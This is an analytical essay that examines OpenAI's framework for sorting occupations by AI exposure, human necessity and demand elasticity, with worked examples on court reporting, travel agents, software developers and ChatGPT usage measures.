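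The court found that a restriction the trial court had enforced did not exist, so the ruling did not loosen the law. It declined to decide whether Skribe's method was reliable. Anyone who labeled the job based on the general belief that court reporters must certify transcripts would miss an exception like this.

A California statute bans electronic recording in most civil cases, but the state's supreme court made an exception in August because of a staff shortage, not because of AI. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) ruled that when no reporter is available and a litigant cannot afford a private one, courts must provide an official record, by recording if necessary. She wrote that an accurate record does not technically require a reporter. The appellate lawyers' blog At the Lectern, in *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting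 most electronic recording* (2026), noted that a poor litigant with a recording would still need to get it transcribed.

Legislators can also tighten the rules. *SF 5303* (2026), a bill introduced in the Minnesota Senate, would stop courts from relying on AI alone for the official record. A qualified reporter would have to review and certify any transcript made with AI, and name the tool. North Dakota's court administrator instead proposed recording every proceeding from January 2026, after which speech-recognition software could produce transcripts in place of stenographers, Government Technology reported. Both were proposals, but they show that the same occupation can gain protection in one state and lose it in another.

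Physical necessity depends on what machines can do, which differs greatly between jobs. The aleximas essay notes that Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on limited routes, and that some warehouses abroad operate around the clock with very few people. Nursing a patient takes a much wider range of movement and judgement than either. Yet the framework gives driving, stacking shelves and bedside care the same kind of protection. Better robots might not change its results, because the exposure scores cover only language models.

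Relational necessity may be the hardest to predict. People could grow used to AI teachers and counsellors, or they could value human ones more as those become rarer. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI may affect tutoring mainly through complete AI tutors, once these work well enough, rather than through help with separate tasks. Such tutors would directly test whether pupils and parents are paying for the person or for the learning.

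### Fewer people in a protected job

Staffing can fall even where a person must still sign off on the work. An Ohio court bought speech-to-text software because its transcript clerk was struggling with a surge in requests. Court News Ohio reports that she still checks every AI draft against the audio before certifying it. If checking drafts is faster than typing transcripts, she can complete more of them, and the court may need fewer people for the same caseload.

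Pay can rise while this happens. In a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, the MIT economist David Autor gave the example of proofreaders. Automation took over simple work such as spell-checking, and the job shifted towards helping people write. The work left to people became more valuable, as the bottleneck argument predicts, and proofreaders' wages rose, but their numbers fell.

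Court reporting in California has more room to grow because so much need is unmet. In the year to March 2024, the state's courts held over a million civil, family and probate hearings and trials without providing a way to make an official transcript. Faster transcription could let the same reporters cover some of these, or let courts manage with fewer reporters. Which of these happens may depend on funding. A lawyer quoted in KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026) said that tight court budgets already work like a hiring freeze.

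## Estimating how demand responds to lower prices

If AI makes transcripts cheaper, courts may order more of them or spend less. Economists measure this response with the own-price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. The framework's third question depends on this number. Richmond did not have measured values, so she used an OpenAI model to estimate the elasticity for each occupation.

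### Why an elasticity of 1 matters

Suppose financial advisers in a city sell 1,000 plans a month at $500 each, and the price falls by 10% to $450. If customers then buy 1,050 plans, a rise of 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. If they buy 1,150, it is 1.5. (Strictly speaking, these numbers are negative, because sales rise when prices fall, but it is simpler to leave out the minus sign.)

Suppose the price fell because AI cut the work on each plan from ten hours to nine. The original 1,000 plans took 10,000 hours. At an elasticity of 0.5, the 1,050 plans take only 9,450 hours, so the city needs fewer advisers. At 1.5, the 1,150 plans take 10,350 hours, which is more work than before. The amount of work stays about the same when the elasticity is close to 1.

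Economists call the extra buying a rebound effect. Sometimes it is so large that a more efficient technology increases the total use of a resource. This is the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Here the resource is working time.

This outcome appears to be the exception, based on OpenAI's own numbers. In the EU edition, Richmond puts the median elasticity for European occupations at about 0.7, so a 10% price cut would raise sales by about 7%. She writes that this would not be enough on its own to make up for the labour saved. She expects stronger growth mainly in occupations with an elasticity of 1 or more.

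Lower prices are most likely to raise demand for services that many people want but cannot afford. OpenAI suggests in its web summary that cheaper tutoring could attract more families, and that cheaper financial advice could reach households that now go without an adviser. Price matters less when something else determines how much people buy, as with firefighting, where demand depends on the number of fires.

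### How OpenAI made its estimates

Richmond built a profile of each occupation from O*NET, including its title, description, tasks and work activities. She asked the model to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice, software features or restaurant service. She then asked it to estimate how much more of this output people, firms and governments would want over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. In this scenario, the price falls because production costs fall, while quality and product scope stay the same. She also instructed the model to ignore AI exposure and not to estimate demand for the workers themselves.

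Under the instructions, the estimate should be higher if a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent purchases or more customized work. It should be closer to zero if emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets, insurance payments, licensing or fixed staffing structures limit the quantity.

Most of these rules are sensible, but they determine much of the result in advance. Firefighters, for example, have a low elasticity partly because the instructions call for low values in emergency and publicly funded services. The ranking therefore provides little independent evidence that the rules are right.

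Licensing is an odd item on the list because a licence limits who can supply a service, not how much of it customers would want at a lower price. Licences also count towards human necessity, so the same licence can give an exposed job both traits that put it in the group that will reorganize.

The report is inconsistent about how Richmond produced the estimates. The main text names GPT-5.4, while the appendix on elasticity names GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. The methodology appendix mentions only structured rules, as it does for human necessity.

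The scenario also holds quality constant, so it misses customers who would buy more if a service became faster or better, as Richmond acknowledges. It does not test whether employers would pass on their savings, because it starts with a lower price for the customer.

A 10% price cut is also small compared with how far AI might lower the cost of some work. If an elasticity of 1.5 still held when the price fell by 80%, customers would buy about eleven times as much. For example, a family that now pays for two hours of tutoring a week would buy 22. Once people have as much as they want, further productivity gains reduce employment. Richmond accepts that this could become a critical part of AI's long-run effect on jobs, though she does not say when.

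### Comparing the estimates with published research

Richmond names graphic designers and software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and firefighters and home health aides among those with the least. The report's text gives numbers for only a few jobs.

| Occupation | OpenAI's estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Home health aides | 0.8 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.8 |
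| Childcare workers | 0.7 |
| Teachers | 0.3 to 0.45 |

The description of home health aides does not fit these numbers. Their elasticity is about twice that of teachers in the same report. It is also slightly above the later European median, though that comparison is rough because the US and European estimates come from separate exercises.

Richmond calls her estimates "largely consistent" with the economics literature and gives two examples. She cites Autor and Dorn (2013) for the point that demand for manual work is often relatively inelastic, which normally means an elasticity below 1. Her estimates for aides, cleaners and childcare workers are all below 1, so they agree with this. At least half of the occupations in the European edition have estimates between 0 and 1. Any number in that range would agree equally well, so the comparison cannot show whether 0.8 is a better estimate than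 0.2.

The number in her other example measures something else. In *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining*, Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg (2025) studied how public school districts in Pennsylvania hire teachers. (Richmond places the study in Wisconsin.) In their model, each district splits a fixed budget between teachers and everything else, including buildings, computers and other staff.

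Angerhofer and colleagues found that when teachers became more expensive, districts spent a larger share of their budgets on them, so hiring fell by less than it would have with a fixed share. With a fixed share, a 1% rise in the cost of a teacher would mean about 1% fewer teachers, an elasticity of 1. They give 0.72 as their preferred estimate of the elasticity, although the regression they describe as preferred shows 0.75. Their other versions range from 0.68 to 0.80.

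This is an employer's demand for workers, which Richmond's prompt explicitly excluded. The model's task was to estimate how much more teaching the public would want if teaching cost less. The two measures can differ widely. For example, when teachers become cheaper, a district can hire more of them and buy fewer computers without enrolling any more children. Even if the measures were comparable, OpenAI's 0.3 to 0.45 would not agree closely with 0.72, because it is only about half as large.

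The error probably does not change the outlook for teachers, because all these values are below 1. But it leaves the report with no comparison between its estimates and measured elasticities of the same kind.

Richmond also reports almost no correlation between elasticity and exposure, and argues that exposure alone is therefore not enough. She is right if the elasticity estimates are accurate. But random numbers would also be uncorrelated with exposure, so the lack of correlation cannot show that the estimates are accurate.

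### Measuring demand or asking a model

Richmond calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework. One reason is that many workers' output has no separate price. A company pays its bookkeeper a salary rather than a fee for each account, and diners pay for a whole meal rather than for each worker's part in it.

Suppose waiters account for 20% of the cost of a meal, and the elasticity of demand for meals is 1.2. If waiters' work becomes 10% cheaper, the meal becomes 2% cheaper and restaurants sell 2.4% more meals. Relative to the cost of waiters' work, the elasticity is only 0.24. A model estimating the elasticity of demand for "restaurant service" could reasonably produce either number, but 1.2 implies that employment rises, while 0.24 implies that it falls.

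Even when a service has its own price, that price may change because demand has changed. Tutors may charge more before exams because more families want lessons. A simple comparison of prices and sales would then suggest that higher prices attract customers. To estimate an elasticity, researchers need price changes that were not caused by demand and records of how much people bought.

Yank-Jacobs (2026) reports in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, has called for a "Manhattan Project" to gather more real-time economic data. Monthly job figures show how many jobs an industry gained or lost, but economists often have to wait for more data to find out why. To measure elasticities, such a project would need prices and quantities from many sellers in many industries. OpenAI cannot get these data from its own records, because ChatGPT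 conversations do not show, for example, how much legal work clients buy when fees fall.

Collecting that much data would take a long time, while a model can produce estimates for every occupation almost at once. Richmond describes her approach as in the spirit of *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (2026) by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, a study supported by OpenAI. They tested GPT models on more than 1,000 classification tasks that people had already done, drawn from over 300 sets of texts. The best models had a median accuracy of 85%. On 23 other measures, such as how polite a message is or how democratic a country is, GPT-5 was closer to the human consensus than individual raters were on 13 and further from it on three, with no clear difference on the other seven.

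The wording of the instructions mattered little in these tests. Asirvatham and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a prompt for rating excerpts from State of the Union speeches on ten qualities. The average correlation with the original ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, depending on the quality.

These results support using GPT to describe a text, but an O*NET profile does not contain the elasticity of demand, so the model has to predict how buyers would behave from what it learned in training. In the study's closest test, GPT estimated national attitudes from its stored knowledge alone, and its answers correlated well with the World Values Survey. But Asirvatham and colleagues did not expect stored knowledge to work as well for individual US counties, and demand for the work of dental hygienists may be a similarly narrow subject.

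This also makes the confusion over GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini more important. Small models labelled texts almost as well as large ones, but they store fewer facts, so the choice of model could matter more for a task that depends on stored knowledge.

Even estimates that correlate highly with the true elasticities can put occupations on the wrong side of 1. Suppose three occupations have true elasticities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model estimates 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The correlation is perfect, but the model puts two of the occupations above 1 when all three are below it.

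Models do differ in how high their ratings are overall, as they did when rating exposure. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had three models rate how much AI could help with the same 114 O*NET tasks. Their average scores were 51, 59 and 68 out of 100. The two Claude models' scores had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini's.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. In a separate test of four prompts, the choice of prompt accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for differences between tasks. One of the four prompts asked the opposite question, about resistance to AI, which may have inflated the effect. Espinal Maya is more optimistic about the method as a whole, because many statistical analyses are unaffected if all scores shift by the same amount. However, such a shift can change the results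 of a framework that sorts occupations by a cut-off.

Economists can combine measured data with a model's estimates. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot assess a model's errors without a validation sample, a set of cases with trustworthy measurements. Otherwise, the choice of model or prompt can change the results dramatically. Even a small sample lets researchers correct the model's estimates, so economists would not have to measure demand for all 921 occupations to learn something useful. Careful estimates for a few dozen services could show whether GPT's elasticities are generally too high or too low, and for which kinds of work.

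### When customers no longer need the worker

Even a perfectly measured elasticity could lead to a wrong prediction about jobs, because customers may get the extra output from software or produce it themselves. For example, the EU edition lists travel agents among the occupations with more elastic demand, because lower prices could bring in new customers or lead people to buy more often. People may well plan more trips if planning becomes cheaper, but they could do so without a travel agent.

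Suppose travel agents plan 1,000 trips a month. AI reduces both the price and the work per trip by 10%, and the elasticity is 1.5, so customers want 1,150 trips planned. If agents plan all of them, their total work grows by 3.5%. If a fifth of the trips go to an app instead, agents plan only 920 and their work falls by about 17%. Their work stays at its original level if the app takes a little over 3% of the trips.

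Travellers have switched in this way before, when airline and hotel websites let them compare prices and book for themselves. They did part of the agent's job in their own time. Bookings can grow while this happens, so growth in bookings is a poor measure of how much work is left for agents. Some agents may do well by handling complicated journeys, but we can't tell how many from an elasticity for travel planning as a whole.

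Richmond notes in the EU edition that her estimates describe demand for output, not labour, but the framework uses them to assess whether employment could grow. It also puts exposed occupations with enough extra demand into the growth group before the check for human necessity, so it sorts them without checking whether the new customers need a person.

The same problem affects other promising occupations. A company that wants more software can have an AI agent write it instead of hiring another developer. OpenAI expects cheaper financial advice to benefit households that cannot afford an adviser today, but those households may be the most likely to ask a chatbot instead.

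To account for this, OpenAI would also need to estimate a cross-price elasticity, which measures how demand for one product changes with the price of another. Here, it would measure how many customers leave human travel agents as the software becomes cheaper. The problem is much smaller where the law requires a person. If every official transcript needs a certified reporter, courts that order more transcripts also create more work for reporters.

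## Placing an occupation in one of the four groups

Richmond sorts occupations with three yes-or-no tests in a fixed order. The first uses the exposure score. The second uses the net employment effect, an estimate of whether employment would rise or fall if AI made workers 10% more productive at their exposed tasks. The third uses human necessity. Testing stops once an occupation is placed in a group, and more than half of all jobs are in occupations placed before the third test.

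### The order of the tests

In the US report, Richmond shows the sequence as a flowchart, which works as follows.

1. If exposed tasks fill too little of the working week, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change (46% of jobs).
2. If exposure is high enough and the net employment effect is positive, the occupation goes into the group that may grow with AI (12%).
3. If exposure is high enough but the net effect is zero or negative, the result depends on whether a person has to stay. Occupations with a strong need for a person will reorganize (24%), and the rest are at high automation risk (18%).

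Of the jobs that pass the exposure test, only a little over a fifth end up in the growth group.

The framework sorts jobs into the growth group before it applies the test of human necessity. In the EU edition, Richmond lists no physical, regulatory or relational need for a person in the work of travel agents or renewable-energy consultants, but she expects lower prices to bring both more business.

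In its web summary, OpenAI asks about the need for a person before it asks about demand, but this is probably just the order of presentation. The summary lists mental-health counsellors among the jobs that could grow. They would be in the group that will reorganize if a strong need for a person decided the group before demand was considered.

### Four occupations as examples

The US report does not list the test results for each occupation, so the answers in this table are inferences from Richmond's descriptions and the published examples.

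| Occupation | High exposure? | Positive net effect? | Must a person stay? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | Yes | No | No | High automation risk |
| Lawyers | Yes | No | Yes | Will reorganize |
| Software developers | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Grow with AI |
| Electricians | No | Not tested | Not tested | Less immediate change |

Data entry keyers copy information from forms and other records into a computer, and almost all of this is screen work. When typing gets cheaper, a company does not have many more forms to type, so new work is unlikely to offset the labour saved. No law requires a human typist, and customers rarely meet one. OpenAI and the press agree that this job belongs in the high-risk group.

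Lawyers also do a lot of exposed work. Their legal protection affects their placement only because the model apparently predicted that lower fees would bring in too few new clients. If cheaper advice attracted many people who now go without a lawyer, the net effect could be positive, and the profession would join the growth group before licensing was considered.

Software developers leave the sequence at the second test, because their highly elastic demand points to many more orders when software gets cheaper.

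The framework places electricians at the first test. AI can help them with estimates and scheduling, but if this paperwork takes six hours of a 40-hour week, only 15% of the job is exposed. Their work requires someone on site, but the framework doesn't use that fact to place them.

### How the net employment effect works

The net employment effect has two parts. The direct effect is the fall in labour needed to produce the same output when workers become more productive. The scale effect is the rise in labour needed because customers buy more. Employment grows if the scale effect is larger than the direct effect.

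OpenAI used a model to estimate both parts. The EU edition describes this as a separate run from the one that produced the elasticities. The scale effect includes extra sales from faster delivery, better quality, wider access and new uses, while the elasticity covers only the response to a lower price. Readers therefore can't work out OpenAI's net effect for an occupation from its elasticity.

This example illustrates the logic and does not reproduce OpenAI's figures. Suppose a business needs 100 hours of labour to produce 100 units, and 90 of those hours go to exposed tasks, which matches the average exposure of jobs in the high-risk group. AI makes workers 10% more productive at these tasks, so they now take 90 ÷ 1.1 = 81.8 hours. The other ten hours don't change. The business now needs 91.8 hours for 100 units, so labour per unit has fallen by 8.2%.

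If labour is the only cost and the business passes on the whole saving, the price also falls by 8.2%. The change in employment then depends on how many more units customers buy. The table uses elasticities of 0.7, the median in the EU edition, and 1.5, which would be high on OpenAI's scale. It assumes each elasticity stays constant as the price falls.

| Elasticity | Labour's share of the price | Change in price | Change in sales | Change in employment |
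|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | −8.2% | +6.2% | −2.5% |
| 1.5 | 100% | −8.2% | +13.7% | +4.4% |
| 1.5 | 60% | −4.9% | +7.8% | −1.0% |

In the last row, the business also has costs that AI does not reduce, such as rent, equipment and materials. The price falls less, so sales grow less, and employment falls slightly even though customers are as sensitive to price as in the row above.

These changes are about as large as those on Richmond's chart, whose scale runs from −4% to +4%. The similarity shows only that a 10% gain on some tasks changes employment slightly, either way.

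### How elastic demand has to be

The same arithmetic gives a simple rule for when employment grows. Call the fall in labour per unit *x*. The price falls by *x* multiplied by labour's share of the price and by the pass-through, which is the part of the saving that reaches customers. Sales rise by roughly the elasticity multiplied by this fall in price. The change in employment is the rise in sales minus the labour saved:

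**change in employment ≈ x × (elasticity × labour's share × pass-through − 1)**

Employment therefore grows when

**elasticity > 1 ÷ (labour's share × pass-through)**

If labour is the only cost and customers get the full saving, the elasticity has to be above 1. That threshold rises to about 1.7 if labour is 60% of the price, and to about 3.3 if the business also keeps half of the saving as profit.

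The scale on Richmond's chart of US elasticities ends at 1.8. At an elasticity of 1.8, employment would grow only if labour's share multiplied by the pass-through exceeded about 0.56. OpenAI still puts 12% of jobs in the growth group, so it must have assumed that customers receive much of the saving, or that better and faster services bring in many more sales. Richmond acknowledges in the EU edition that she did not observe pass-through separately, so readers can't tell how much of the growth group depends on either assumption.

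In this formula, the exposure score affects the size of the result through *x*, but not whether it is positive or negative. If two occupations have the same elasticity, labour share and pass-through, but AI can speed up 60% of the work in one and 90% in the other, employment either grows in both or shrinks in both. Exposure determines whether an occupation reaches the second test, but the result of that test depends on the market for what the workers produce.

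Because the sorting uses only the sign of the employment effect, small errors can move an occupation to another group. In the example with 90% exposure and labour as the only cost, changing the elasticity by 0.1 changes the employment effect by a little over 0.8 percentage points, so an estimate of 1.05 instead of 0.95 would turn a small decline into small growth.

An error matters most for occupations without a strong need for a person. If physical therapists' net effect turned from slightly positive to slightly negative, they would at worst move to the group that will reorganize. The need for a person is much weaker in software development. If software developers' elasticity were 1.5 and labour made up 60% of the price of software, their net effect would be the −1.0% in the table, and they would move from the growth group to the high-risk group.

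The EU edition has a partial remedy. It places occupations with a weak need for a person in the reorganizing group if the estimated decline is no more than 0.5%, so a decline of 1.0% does not qualify. The US report does not mention this exception, and its description of the high-risk group includes jobs where the effect of demand is "ambiguous".

### Unclear points in the published rule

The US report gives two values for the exposure cut-off. The label on Richmond's chart is "half-week cutoff", which would be 20 hours of a 40-hour week, or 50%, but the text above the chart puts the cut-off at roughly 15 hours, or 37.5%. The lower value is probably right, because Richmond also gives the US cut-off as 15 hours in the EU edition. The difference would affect an occupation with 17 hours of exposed work, which meets only the 15-hour cut-off.

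The chart's horizontal axis adds to the doubt. It shows the share of time spent on tasks that are "strongly AI-applicable", while the rest of the report uses theoretical exposure, which gives full credit to tasks that need extra software. Richmond does not explain the difference. If the axis uses a narrower measure, 37.5% on the chart could correspond to a higher theoretical exposure.

She also describes the group with less immediate change in two ways. In the flowchart, an occupation belongs there if AI cannot do enough of its work. Elsewhere in the US report, she defines the group as occupations where exposure, human necessity and elasticity together do not yet clearly indicate one outcome. An occupation with high exposure and mixed evidence on demand would fit this broader definition, but the flowchart would place it in another group.

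Her discussion of moderately exposed jobs has a similar problem. She writes that these jobs can still face disruption if the exposed tasks are central to the role, the need for a person is flexible and lower prices don't raise demand. This is sensible, but the flowchart has no test for whether a task is central. An administrative job just below the cut-off goes into the group with less immediate change even if it meets all three conditions.

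It is also unclear whether ChatGPT use affected the sorting. The flowchart does not include it. But in the methodology appendix, Richmond writes that realized exposure, OpenAI's estimate of how much exposed work already shows up in ChatGPT use, "defines the scale of possible change". She then writes that the combined measures sort the occupations. Realized exposure can't be the measure behind the cut-off, since it averages only 24% even in the high-risk group. If it influenced the groups in some other way, using ChatGPT data to check them would be partly circular.

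The US job totals of 147.9 and 153.7 million may differ because some occupations lack the data needed to sort them. Richmond does not explain the US gap, but in the EU edition she gives no group to occupations without an exposure score.

### Why the lists of examples disagree

The three tests help identify the source of the disagreement over software developers. Axios and Kollmeyer put software work in the growth group, which fits its high elasticity. OpenAI's web summary uses developers as an example of a job that will reorganize, on the grounds that clients and institutions still need people to exercise judgement and take responsibility. To be placed in that group, developers would need a net effect of zero or less. Their work would also have to strongly require a person or qualify for the EU edition's exception for small declines.

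The press accounts probably reflect the actual sorting better than the web summary does. The summary calls its examples "plausible", which suggests that OpenAI chose them to illustrate the idea rather than taking them from the results. The difference matters a lot to a developer, because employment could rise in one group and fall in the other.

The disagreement over teachers comes from the first test, exposure. Their low elasticity makes a positive net effect unlikely, and their work strongly needs a person, so their group depends on how exposed they are. Teachers go in the group that will reorganize if their exposure is above the cut-off, as in the web summary, and in the group facing less immediate change if it is below, as in the press accounts. A teacher who spends 17 hours a week on lesson plans, grading and other exposed work would fall between the two published versions of the cut-off.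 O*NET also has separate entries for different kinds of teachers, so some could be in each group.

Kollmeyer also puts editing in the high-risk group but technical writers in the group that will reorganize, which is hard to explain. Under the flowchart, both must have high exposure and no expected growth, so only the need for a person can separate them. Neither job normally requires a licence or physical work. Perhaps the model rated technical writers as accountable for the accuracy of safety instructions, or perhaps an exception for small declines also applied in the US. OpenAI would have to publish the scores for both occupations to settle this.

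### What outsiders need to repeat the sorting

In April, Richmond promised a technical appendix with more details of the method and tests of its robustness. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's main pages for this research did not mention one. OpenAI's *Research and analysis* page describes its economic publications in general terms. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers ChatGPT usage data for download. Its page has a heading for report data and methodology, but the page's text mentions neither the appendix nor a file listing each occupation's group. Either could still be under that heading or elsewhere on OpenAI's website.

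The usage data cannot replace such a file. OpenAI's data dictionary for version 1.0 lists 16 files, all containing shares or rankings of ChatGPT messages. They break the messages down by categories such as topic, age group, US state and work activity, but not by occupation or the framework's groups. The release OpenAI announced in October also reports use by work activity.

An outsider can approximate the first test with the public ratings from 2023, the O*NET task lists and official employment figures, but would still have to choose a cut-off and estimate how long workers spend on each task. For the other two tests, the outsider would have to write new prompts and run them through a model. If the results differed from OpenAI's, nobody could tell whether the prompts, the model or the time estimates caused the difference.

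Richmond's EU edition lists what someone would need to repeat the analysis properly: the exact prompts, the model version, the versions of the estimation methods, the run dates, the individual responses and the results for each occupation. She calls the European results a reproducible benchmark and names the versions of her estimation methods. But the report does not include the prompts or the full results, so only OpenAI can reproduce the benchmark.

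Mouchel and colleagues have shown that more openness is practical. They released their exposure index with the code and data behind it. They also stored every answer from their models, so they can recalculate the main results under different assumptions without rerunning the models. They argue that anyone who publishes an index for use in policy should state these assumptions, report the results under alternative ones and update the index as AI changes.

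Even a simple spreadsheet would help, with one row for each occupation and columns for exposure, human necessity, the direct and scale effects, the number of jobs and the final group. Readers could use it to see how many jobs are close to a boundary, test both versions of the exposure cut-off and find out which list of examples is right.

### What a 10% gain leaves out

A 10% gain is convenient for comparing occupations, but it is small. The 2023 ratings count a task as exposed only if AI can halve the time it takes, which is a productivity gain of 100%. Companies will not achieve this on every exposed task within two or three years, so the average gain will be lower, though it could still be much more than 10%.

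A larger gain can turn growth into decline. The next table again uses 90% exposure and full pass-through, with labour at 60% of the original price. The elasticity is set at 1.8, the top of the scale on Richmond's chart.

| Speed of exposed work | Labour per unit | Change in price | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | −8.2% | −4.9% | +9.5% | +0.5% |
| Twice as fast | −45% | −27% | +76% | −3% |
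| Nine times as fast | −80% | −48% | +224% | −35% |

This is because the other costs stay the same. As the business needs less labour, wages fall from 60% of the price to 45% when exposed work is twice as fast, and to 23% when it is nine times as fast. Further savings on labour then do less to lower the price and attract customers. The framework would put this occupation in the growth group based on the first row.

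The table still assumes that customers respond just as strongly to price cuts after the price has almost halved, which favors employment. Richmond concedes that very large gains could outpace demand, but she does not publish the sorting for a larger gain, so readers cannot see which occupations would leave the growth group first.

Some evidence suggests that AI use can grow very quickly once people start to delegate whole tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz, Richmond and colleagues, studies OpenAI's Codex, a tool that can carry out multi-step tasks on its own. It reports that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI itself, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured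 in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. This doesn't mean productivity rose as much, since much of the text may be drafts or of little use. OpenAI's staff are also unusually heavy users, but the figures still suggest that 10% is a cautious assumption for workplaces that adopt these tools fully.

The framework also does not fully account for changes in wages. In the first example, labour per unit fell by 8.2%. If workers received the whole gain as higher pay, their hourly wages would rise by about 9%, and the cost and price of each unit would stay the same. Customers would buy no more than before, so employment would fall by 8.2% whatever the elasticity. Wages could also fall if people who lose their jobs in one occupation compete for jobs in another. Employment there might hold steady because pay has fallen, which workers would be unlikely to consider growth.

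The framework also doesn't fully account for how changes in one occupation affect others. If AI makes building plans cheaper, more projects may go ahead, and builders will need more electricians. Electricians would gain from this even though AI does little of their work. But if many office workers lose income, restaurants and hairdressers may lose customers. Richmond lists spillovers, demand in related industries and the wider effects of income and prices among the things the framework captures only in part.

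Tasks can also move from one occupation to another. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) examined more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users in eight occupation groups, such as marketing, engineering and sales. Most messages were about general work such as writing emails. Of the messages about more specialized tasks, 43.5% concerned work that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's. For example, a marketer who used to wait for a developer can now write a simple script.

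These figures probably overstate how much work has moved, because people have more reason to ask for help with tasks they don't know well. Asking about a contract also doesn't mean the company needs fewer lawyers, and Chin and Richmond caution that they are not estimating which occupations will gain or lose jobs. But the framework assumes that each occupation keeps its current tasks, which can lead it to understate or overstate the risk to a job. People in other jobs may produce some of the additional software that is supposed to keep developers employed. Among customer-experience staff, 77% of specialized messages were about other occupations' tasks. A customer service representative who takes on some marketing and technical work may keep a job that the framework places at high risk.

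## Checking the groups against how ChatGPT is used

The ratings, labels and elasticities behind the four groups are all judgements, many of them made by language models. Richmond used ChatGPT conversations to compare the groups with what people do. She found that people used ChatGPT more for the tasks of high-risk jobs than for those of jobs facing less immediate change, and she presents this as validation of the framework. But most of the difference comes from the exposure scores she started with.

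### How OpenAI calculates realized exposure

Realized exposure is OpenAI's estimate of the share of an occupation's working time that is both theoretically exposed and reflected in work-related ChatGPT use. OpenAI matched work-related conversations on consumer accounts from the second half of 2025 to O*NET tasks, then compared each task's share of those conversations with its share of all US working time. A task counts as fully realized if the two shares are equal, and as half realized if its share of conversations is half its share of working time.

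As an example with invented numbers, suppose bookkeeping clerks spend 10% of their week reconciling bank transactions, and this task takes up 0.2% of all US working time. If it accounts for only 0.05% of work-related ChatGPT use, it appears a quarter as often as expected. It therefore adds 10 points to the clerks' theoretical exposure but only 2.5 to their realized exposure.

Some tasks appear more often than expected, and OpenAI caps these at full use. Suppose the clerks also spend 5% of their week writing letters, a task that takes up 0.5% of US working time but 3% of ChatGPT use. That is six times the expected rate. Without the cap, the task would add 30 points to the clerks' score, although it fills only 5% of their week. With the cap, it adds 5. For the whole occupation, the calculation is

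**realized exposure = sum over exposed tasks of: share of the job's time × (share of ChatGPT use ÷ share of US working time, at most 1)**

Because the formula compares shares, it measures what people use ChatGPT for rather than how much they use it. If everyone sent twice as many messages about the same mix of tasks, every score would stay the same. A realized exposure of 24% therefore does not mean workers do 24% of their work with ChatGPT. Richmond plans to index later updates to the 2025 level so that they can show growth, but the formula still determines that starting level.

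### What the cap leaves out

OpenAI calls the gap between theoretical and realized exposure the capability overhang. Richmond finds a gap in all 22 broad job categories she charts. This is partly due to how the measures are defined, since realized exposure counts only exposed tasks and caps each one, so it can't exceed theoretical exposure. The size of the gap is more informative, but it also depends on how ChatGPT use is spread across tasks.

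Weighted by employment, realized exposure averages about 13.5% across the four groups. If the shares in the formula cover all the matched conversations, only about 13.5% of work-related use counts towards the scores. The rest exceeds the cap or is for tasks that the 2023 ratings do not treat as exposed. The overhang can therefore be large even when people use ChatGPT a lot, if they use it mostly for a few tasks.

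Survey evidence suggests that the way software sorts conversations makes this concentration worse. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which of their main O*NET tasks they do with AI. They compared the answers with task data from chat logs, including an earlier set from ChatGPT. The software classed more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. In most jobs, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

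If OpenAI's matching for the framework had the same problem, the cap would discard most of the use recorded under editing. The matching would also undercount use for the lawyer's task of drafting documents, because a classifier given only the text may not label a request to tighten a paragraph as legal work. Bick and colleagues found that the ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in their survey. The cap stops a few catch-all tasks from inflating the scores, but it can't reassign misclassified conversations to the right tasks.

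### Use in the four groups

The table shows Richmond's averages for each group. The last two columns and the bottom row are calculated from them.

| Occupation group | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Capability overhang | Realized as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 66 points | 26% |
| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 50 points | 31% |
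| Will reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 52 points | 22% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 21 points | 23% |
| All four, weighted by jobs | 53.6% | 13.5% | 40 points | 25% |

Realized exposure is almost the same in the high-risk group (23.8%) and the growth group (22.7%), so usage does not help to tell them apart, even though the framework predicts employment pressure in the first and possible growth in the second. This is expected because the groups differ mainly in how customers respond to cheaper output. A graphic designer may use ChatGPT just as much whether clients order more designs or cut their budgets.

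Usage also adds little to the exposure scores. If every group had realized the same 25% of its theoretical exposure, the high-risk group would have scored 22.7%, the reorganizing group 16.9% and the group with less immediate change 6.9%. All three are within about two points of the published figures, but the growth group would have scored 18.3%, more than four points below its actual 22.7%. Software development may explain part of this gap, since people often use ChatGPT to write code, but Richmond does not break the group down by occupation.

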